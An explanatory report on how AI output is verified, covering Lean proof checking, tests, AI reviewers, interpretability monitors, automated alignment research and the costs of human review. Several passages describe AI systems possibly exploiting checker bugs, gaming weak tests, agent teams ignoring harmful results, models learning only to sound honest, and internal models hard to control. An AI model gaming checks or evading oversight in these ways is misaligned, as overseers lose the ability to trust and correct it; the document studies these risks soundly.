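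| Task | Check without case-by-case review | What a pass guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program verifies every step | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether it is the statement people meant |
| Tested software | A computer runs the tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | Every other case, and whether the expected results were right |
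| Empirical claim | An experiment or measurement | The prediction held under those conditions | What caused the result, and whether it would hold elsewhere |
| Professional judgement | Comparison with experts' answers or later outcomes | The system does well on average | Whether this particular decision was right |
| Choice about what to want | None, apart from consistency with stated goals | Nothing about the goals themselves | What the goals should be |

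### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that human experts have vetted.

Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean first needs a definition: a number is even if it is twice some whole number. The proof is that if *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. A small program called the kernel goes through this step by step. It confirms that the proof uses the definition correctly, that each equation follows from a rule already in the library, and that the last line is the claim. If somebody tries to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, at some point a step won't follow from the ones before it, and the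 kernel will reject the proof. (Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so the kernel does a much stricter version of the check that stops a programmer from putting a date where a number belongs.)

A harder theorem needs more steps, but the kernel checks them in the same way. Each step relies on earlier steps, definitions or axioms (statements mathematicians accept without proof). If the axioms are true and every step is valid, the conclusion is true, regardless of who found the proof or whether anyone can explain why it works.

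This happened with the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in autumn 2026. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently nobody had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help." Her complaint matters to anyone who wants to learn from the proof, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

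In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from an *n* by *n* grid of numbers. Both combine all the products that take one entry from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but the proofs establish that the permanent cannot be calculated with only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. In Anthropic's version, the number of operations grows at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*. This eventually outgrows any polynomial *n*^*k*, which equals exp(*k* log *n*).

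Anthropic's Claude found a proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that no mathematician had checked the whole proof by hand when it came out. But in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers the Lean check more certain than anything a journal would normally demand.

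Proofs without a formal version still need a careful reader. OpenAI's autumn release eventually came to 722 papers. OpenAI has retracted three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for a classic network problem. The algorithm's main ideas came almost entirely from AI, and three human authors carefully verified the argument and then simplified it. People can now avoid much of that work by having an AI write the formal version too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains to other mathematicians how to check their own papers this way.

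### Proving the right statement

Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof even when it proves the wrong statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only the first.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false, even though Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

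Nobody could then prove that statement, so people would notice this particular mistake. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally requires a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3, any claim about such numbers can be proved, because there are none. The kernel would accept the proof, and readers might believe that a famous problem had been solved.

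In the invariant subspace problem, one word can determine whether a proof is new. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Mathematicians had long known of counterexamples in Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths. The open question was about Hilbert spaces, where they also have angles. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample in a Hilbert space, found by Claude. If the Lean version had mentioned only a Banach space, it would have correctly proved something already known. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced each term in the formal statement back to its definition and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. The audit comes from a little-known website, but anyone with the files can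 repeat it.

Some statements are much harder to read. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom has formalised its proof, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but not against mistakes that would make it too easy to prove.

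Readers also have to check that the formal theorem is the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code covered the main theorem.

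Checking the statement is still far less work than checking the proof. When Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, it produced 13 million lines of code in about eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote one line, the statement of the goal. A separate program then confirmed that Anthropic had proved the same statement as Mathlib's. The person now checks that the proof establishes the right statement instead of reading the argument, and experts can do that once for a whole library.

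### What if the checker has a bug?

A proof checker is software too, and in 2026 AI agents became very good at finding its bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) refers to two reports from August on faults in the kernel of Lean, which de Moura created. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a fault instead of finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had never seen an agent try this unless somebody had asked it to.

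The usual protection is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people. Claude also wrote a new checker, under Breitner's close supervision, together with a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the new checker is not wholly independent of that kernel. The compiler that turns the new checker into a working program could also have a bug, so Breitner used AI to make a second version in another programming language. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

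Mathematicians began checking a 17-million-line, AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis within hours of its release in November. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that an independent checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that the code proved that statement, and several checkers had accepted the proof. A false proof would get through only if all of these checkers missed the same error.

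### Software that passes its tests

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects, so it can find mistakes but can't rule them out.

Suppose an AI writes a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A careful tester tries every year from 1901 to 2099, and all 199 answers are right. The program is still wrong about 2100, because years that end in two zeros are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. To find the error, the tester needed to know the rule, or at least to think of trying a year outside that range. If the AI had also written the tests, it would probably have expected 2100 to be a leap year, and the program would have passed that test too.

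A formal proof can cover every year, but it only shows that the program matches a written specification. If the specification wrongly defines a leap year as any year divisible by four, a program with the same mistake can be proved correct. Most software has no complete specification. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a working blogging website, written entirely in Lean, that passes two official sets of tests. The programmer proved a few of its properties and concluded that it was only partly "correct by construction" and somewhat ready for real use.

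Weak tests can also make AI look better than it is. The benchmark SWE-bench measures how well models fix real bugs by running tests on their fixes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that weak tests and leaked solutions had inflated SWE-bench scores severalfold. That estimate is from 2025 and doesn't apply to today's models, but any company that accepts AI code because it passes the tests runs the same risk.

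### Facts, judgements and goals

Scientists can check a claim about the world by experiment. Ross King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that this check has an advantage because nature, though it may be hard to understand, isn't trying to deceive anyone. King's robot Adam checked hypotheses this way years before language models existed. It proposed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis based on the results.

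An experiment guarantees less than a proof. For example, Polish endoscopists' detection rates measurably fell, but researchers still disagree about why. Experiments also take time, and some are too dangerous or expensive to run. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error" and thinks people are still better at telling important questions from ones that are merely easy to answer.

Experiments often can't settle questions of professional judgement, so evaluators usually ask other experts, but the experts disagree. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals compared AI and human work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues note that agreement among the graders was limited. A good score on such a test is a reason to trust a system's work in general, but it can't show whether a particular legal strategy or treatment plan was right.

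Some tasks require a decision about goals that measurement cannot settle. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents such a task, one that was impossible to complete in full. The agents had to write software to select which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

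In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even if the software never treated anyone by mistake. Staying within the budget would limit treatment to 14 people, so at least half of the sepsis cases would go untreated. Testing can measure how many cases each version misses and what it costs. But even with a more accurate program, somebody would still have to decide how much a hospital should spend to save a life, though the choice would be less painful.

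### When one AI checks another

When no proof or test can verify an AI's work, an organisation can have a second AI review it. This is fast, and the second AI doesn't get tired. The review helps less if the two AIs tend to make the same mistakes.

Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors together miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, and 10% if they always miss the same ones. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of errors and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss a share *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

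| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Errors missed by both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Adding more copies of the same model may not solve the problem. Suppose a model misses 100 of every 1,000 errors, 50 because it cannot detect them and 50 by chance. A second copy would reduce the number missed to about 53, but no number of copies could bring it below 50.

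A weaker second reviewer with different blind spots from the first can therefore be more useful than a stronger one with the same blind spots. If the weaker reviewer misses 30% of errors, independently of the first, only 30 in 1,000 get past both, compared with 55 for a second model that misses 10% with a correlation of 0.5. This is a reason to use models from different companies, and perhaps to keep a person. *Humanity's First Exam* found that people and models tended to fail on different questions, which suggests that their misses are less correlated than those of two similar models. But the person's advantage disappears if they see the AI's answer first and tend to agree with it. An organisation should estimate the correlation, rather than assume it, by counting how many of a set of known errors get past both reviewers.

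### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A second check can also fail for reasons other than shared blind spots. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the sepsis task either to a single agent or to a team of nine, all running the same model. The team's project manager split the program into eight parts, one for each of the eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

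Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but the results were still unreliable.

The agents could apparently have found the problem, since the same model usually did better when it worked alone. In teams, they were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result if they found one. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after research on bystanders who don't help because others are present. Averaged over the models, a single agent's software caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers accounted for whether any agent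 had tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole project and to make one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change any file. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. It was also the most reliable remedy when agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, though it closed only part of the gap for one model.

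The explanation is less certain than the remedy. Another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the agents' transcripts and recorded what each agent had tested or ignored. It already knew how each run had turned out, which may have led it to see more neglect in the bad runs. In the news task, the same behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams that mix models might behave differently. The remedy also only brings a team up to the standard of one agent. If that agent would make a poor trade-off between lives and money when working alone, appointing it safety lead won't correct the decision.

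### Monitors that look inside a model

Reviewers normally see only what an AI writes or does. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside it, which could give a monitor evidence that the output doesn't contain. For example, a model might produce an ordinary answer while its internal activity marks the prompt as a possible test. A monitor with this evidence might catch errors that an AI reviewer reading the same answer would miss.

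Anthropic already runs monitors based on this research. But in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team's tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has made progress in translating a model's internal activity into text but has found it difficult to give a complete account of how a model works. Its assessment is believable because the team built the tools and has good reason to want them to succeed. Such a monitor can still be useful as an additional check, but it would be a mistake to remove a better check because the monitor had raised no alarm.

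### AI that does research on AI

Unlike a misread scan, a mistake in AI research can spread to later models and the tests used to check them. Suppose an AI writes a test of its successor's honesty, and the test mistakenly rewards answers that only sound candid. Developers keep the version that scores highest, and that version helps write the next test. After a few rounds, they might have a model that scores very high on honesty but has mainly learned to sound honest. They would struggle to notice because the test they would use to find the problem is itself flawed.

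This matters most for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. People who favour automating it argue that AI already does a growing share of the work that makes models more capable, so safety work will fall behind if people do all of it by hand. The volume of work is also too large for people alone. Srinivasan and colleagues tested about 15 arrangements of agents on five models, typically about 30 times each, so the sepsis task alone probably took around 2,000 runs. Most of those runs produced a transcript for each of at least nine agents, and no small team could read them all closely.

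Parts of alignment research also have good checks. If an AI proposes a better monitor, researchers can plant known faults and count how many it finds. Breitner's checker is an even better example, since an AI wrote it and it later helped verify an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People could rely on it because it came with a formal proof and other checkers gave the same answer.

The main argument against automation is that nobody could define "safe" in Lean. Researchers have to judge whether a test measures what they care about, and whether good behaviour in the test will continue in untried situations. Models have been weak at this kind of work, although that may change quickly. When models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. A model that studies its own successor may also share its successor's blind spots. And if the model had aims that its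 developers didn't intend, its research on unintended aims would be the work they could trust least.

Both sides could accept a division of work in which AI runs experiments and proposes methods wherever an independent check exists, and people decide what to measure and whether the evidence is good enough to act on. They disagree about how much of alignment research has such a check. Automation could make AI safer sooner if most of it does, but if the important parts depend on judgement, a laboratory could produce thousands of results and still not know whether its next model was safe.

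The laboratories describe people working mostly at the beginning and end of recent mathematical projects. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic's staff wrote the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, while Claude agents checked each other's intermediate statements. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument for the invariant subspace problem before publishing it. OpenAI released its October results on the recommendation of an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. For many of these results, people could leave the intermediate work to AI because a proof checker verified it. In alignment research, people working only at the beginning and end would have to catch far more errors themselves.

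In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. In response, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

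The employees have seen models that outsiders can't test, though "many" is not a count and their fears don't measure the danger. They are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would protect the public from some kinds of misuse. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. One reason is that an internal model can still write the code and tests for the next one.

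## What human review costs and how it limits productivity

Where no proof checker or test can replace a human reviewer, someone has to spend time reading the AI's output. That time limits how much AI can speed up the work, however fast the AI becomes.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a consultant needs ten hours for a report, eight to draft it and two to review it. If AI writes the draft instantly and for nothing, the report still takes two hours, so the job is at most five times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to predict that competition would push people out of the loop. If AI makes drafting *s* times faster:

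speed-up = 10 ÷ (hours of review + 8 ÷ *s*)

| Drafting speed | Review takes 2 hours | Review takes 1 hour | Review takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 times faster | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 times faster | 4.8 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Instant | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |

Once drafting is ten times faster, halving the review time helps more than making the drafting instant. But review could easily get slower, because a consultant who receives a draft from AI has to look for weak points they would already know about if they had written it. Margondai and colleagues point out that the popular claim that AI does professional tasks around a hundred times faster and more cheaply counts only the cost of running the model, and leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the work.

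The number of reports also matters. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week can spend two hours on each of 20 reports. If AI produces 25 a week, the backlog grows by five a week and reaches 13 weeks of work after a year. If AI produces 100, the reviewer can spend 24 minutes on each or leave 80 unread. The firm could hire more reviewers or ask for fewer reports, but reviewing less is cheaper and quicker to arrange. If the firm reviews only the riskiest fifth, as under selective escalation, the average review time falls to 24 minutes per report and the maximum speed-up rises from five times to 25.

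### A company that doubled its output of code

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can inspect before they are merged into the shared program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

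The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have achieved the increase by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and may or may not have come from AI. Even the 1.5 estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

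The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
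| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing than before, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had 310. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, growing slightly faster than the number of reviewers. But the number that no other person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

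Delays suggest that reviewers couldn't keep up. During 2025 the slowest tenth of pull requests took increasingly long to finish, and at the peak they took at least about 66 hours. The delays shortened in 2026 as more pull requests skipped human review. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the cutoff for the slowest tenth peaked at 114 hours and then stayed around 73, compared with 63 before the rise. Pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, although they went through no more rounds of revision than others. This is weaker evidence of a queue, because they may have been harder to understand in ways that their size doesn't capture.

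Review did not, however, stop the company from doubling its output. When the queue grew, the company let software do more of the reviewing and approving. This changed the amount of review per item, which must stay fixed for Amdahl's law to set a limit.

It is hard to say what the company lost, because the evidence rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviewers caught the same errors. But people reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, and the researchers couldn't tell whether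 those bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

The company also paid for AI drafting. Its spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is roughly $20 per pull request, or 15 minutes of work by an engineer who costs $80 an hour. Other companies would probably see smaller gains, because this one put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

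Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though the size of the gap depends on which projects are studied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users may have caused it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied a broader collection of AI-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found that most got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. People often took part by giving instructions to an agent, so counting human comments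 could overstate the amount of independent review.

### More code, but few extra releases

A pull request is only one step towards a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026 to measure how far the gains from AI extend through the steps towards a product. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

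The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
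| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits came with a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people still having to review changes, combine them and decide what to release.

To estimate how much this bottleneck limits output, they used a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. Extra code is useless without extra human effort if the elasticity is zero, while enough code could raise output without limit if it is one or above. They estimated it at 0.25. At that level, if 1% more code at first yields 0.8% more finished work, even an unlimited supply of code would raise finished work by only 71% if human effort at the next stage stayed the same. The consultant's fivefold limit was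 higher because the consultant could use the eight hours saved on drafting to review more reports.

The pattern in the table fits a shortage of human attention, but other explanations fit parts of it too. The steepest fall, between lines of code and files, comes before a colleague would normally see the work, and AI may simply write longer code for the same job. A developer who gets twice as much done on one project has still worked on only one project. A team can also put more improvements into each release without releasing more often. The elasticity doesn't show which explanation is right, because the model assumes AI output that needs review is worth nothing until somebody reviews it. The company that He and colleagues studied plainly didn't treat unreviewed output as worthless.

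Customers may also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new applications during their first three months did not increase. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Faster review would not help with either problem. The data exclude most software that companies write for themselves, which can be valuable without being released.

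### Fewer readings and more cancers

Neither study of programmers measured safety well. The Swedish MASAI trial measured both safety and workload, in a screening programme where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022 to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI.

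In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the roughly 7% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to reveal only after reading the image themselves.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
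|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists using AI in the trial did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per thousand women, with almost the same number of false alarms. Assuming each reading took one minute, they saved about 800 hours. The trial didn't measure reading time, so we don't know whether each reading took longer with AI.

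A screening programme also needs to track the cancers it misses. Some of these appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next round is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cases. The difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the reduced workload did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but it doesn't show that AI reduced them.

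Screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings, which is a little surprising. Some benefit may come in later rounds, or some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly to do harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, which is mildly reassuring. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

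The trial can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers. But the radiologists clearly did more than approve the software's judgement. The software gave 3,800 women the top score of 10, while radiologists called back only 1,110 women in the whole AI group. Automatically recalling everyone with a 10 would have sent more than three times as many women for further tests. Radiologists had instructions to call back the 655 women with the very highest scores unless the alarm was obviously false, yet they called back just 39% of them.

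### Will any bottleneck stay human?

If people remain the bottleneck, their work could become more valuable as AI improves. Economists disagree about how long that would last, mainly because their models use different assumptions.

O-ring models of production are named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer used the accident in 1993 to illustrate production in which one bad step can ruin everything, as aleximas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. They assume that output depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together, and that a worker who hands some steps to a machine spends the time saved on the rest.

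Suppose a job has five steps and a worker gets each one right 90% of the time, so the whole job comes out right 59% of the time. If a machine takes over four steps and gets each right 99% of the time, success rises to 86%. Improving the worker's remaining step from 90% to 95% now adds 4.8 percentage points to the success rate, compared with 3.3 before. The worker can also give that step the time the other four used to take. Workers' total income can therefore rise when AI takes over part of their work, but only while people are worth employing for at least one step. Gans and Goldfarb also find that, even if machines improve smoothly, automation may not be profitable until firms automate several steps together, so a job that has seemed secure for years could change suddenly.

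Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that verification is the step that stays scarce. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) Their key assumption is that computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying that work depends on human time and experience and falls much more slowly.

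Suppose AI cuts the cost of drafting a contract from $1,000 to $10, but checking it still costs $300. Skipping the check causes an average loss of $500, of which the firm bears $100 and its clients bear $400. The firm saves $200 by skipping the check, but the firm and its clients together lose $200. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push many firms into this position. They also expect fewer people to be able to check contracts and other work, because firms automate the junior jobs where people learn how, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

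Catalini and colleagues' prediction that organisations will deploy more unchecked work fits what happened at the software company. But their assumption about cost doesn't hold everywhere. Computers can now verify enormous mathematical proofs in minutes, and automated review at that company spread to most pull requests in under a year. Catalini and colleagues reply that automated review creates false confidence because of shared blind spots, but an organisation can use known errors to test for these. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure the cost of verification in any real firm.

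Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Demirer and colleagues say it extends the bottleneck argument by separating bottleneck work from accessory work. Bottleneck work is the work that growth can't continue without, and in Restrepo's model the economy eventually automates all of it. People may still do some accessory work, but growth no longer depends on them.

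Once AI takes over drafting, the consultant's review is the bottleneck, so the firm has a strong reason to automate it next. If $5 of computing power can review a report as well as the consultant can, the firm has little reason to pay the consultant much more than $5 to do it. The consultant may still earn money by presenting findings to clients who prefer to meet a person, but the firm could keep growing without those meetings.

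The O-ring model and Restrepo's could each be right about a different period, since a worker's last remaining step can become very valuable shortly before machines can do it. The studies of programmers don't settle the issue, because they measured how much AI output depended on people up to 2026, and review was being automated during those years. Restrepo's assumption would fail for any work that is valuable because a person does it, such as a verdict from a jury of fellow citizens. If customers want or the law requires a human reviewer no matter how accurate the machine is, better machines won't remove that bottleneck, though people might change what they require.

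### The time saved and the scrutiny promised

Managers often promise that AI will save staff time and that staff will carefully check everything it produces. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that managers can't fully keep both promises when AI does analytical work. To find an error in an analysis, a reviewer has to already know the right analysis or work it out. The AI's version is unnecessary if the reviewer already knows the right one, and working it out means doing the work that the AI was supposed to save.

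Suppose a police analyst has to summarise 40 witness statements, and reading them takes ten hours. An AI summary takes a minute. If the summary cites a statement for each claim, the analyst might check all the citations in half an hour. But if the AI left out a witness who saw a second car, nothing in the summary would reveal it. The analyst can be sure to find it only by reading all 40 statements, which takes the ten hours the AI had saved. Reading eight at random takes two hours and gives a one in five chance of finding the omission.

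The analyst in the example can also give up some of the time saved in exchange for some scrutiny. Checking what an analysis contains can be much quicker than producing it, even if checking for omissions isn't. The new process should also be compared with what the police did before. If a supervisor used to read only the analyst's summary, nobody was checking for omissions then either, although the analyst had at least read the statements.

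Relins and Birks make a conceptual argument and don't measure how long officers spend on review. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI, such as language models, until researchers have ways to test it for particular police tasks. They prefer narrow tools where those would do the job.

Their dilemma concerns general-purpose AI that takes over somebody's analysis, so it doesn't conflict with MASAI, where radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. They think human oversight can work with narrow tools, which have a known error rate on one task and leave the person to do something different. The MASAI software produced a score and some marks, and a radiologist still read the image.

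The saving also depended on an unusual practice in which two radiologists ordinarily read each mammogram. The trial mostly removed the second reading. A police force with one analyst per case has no second reading to remove. Even in Sweden, keeping one radiologist for every mammogram limits the saving to about half, and the trial came close to that limit.

To reduce radiologists' work much further, a hospital would have to let the software read some mammograms alone. If it did so for all those with scores of 1 to 7, around 70% of the total, radiologists would do nearly 80% fewer readings than under double reading. MASAI didn't test this, so its results can't show how many cancers would be missed. A later trial could count them, because a woman with a missed cancer usually returns with symptoms and Sweden records the diagnosis in a cancer registry, though no such registry exists for witnesses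 left out of police summaries.

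## Who answers for the decision, and what the law requires

Suppose the witness missing from the police summary would have cleared a suspect, and the police charge the suspect. The analyst blames the software. The software company points to its warning that users should check every summary, and the police reply that nobody had time to check them all. Many people want a human to sign off on AI's work mainly so that somebody answers for the result, whether or not that person makes it more accurate.

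### Harm that is nobody's fault

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. On the usual view, people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can choose to act differently. With ordinary machines, this test settles who is at fault. Someone who burns down a house by using a candle carelessly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A learning machine changes with experience, so neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do in a particular case.

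One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies. Its programmers made it favor false alarms over missed cancers, which are worse. Some healthy patients will hear that they have cancer, which harms them. But the programmers made the best choice available, and the clinic had no way to know which results were wrong.

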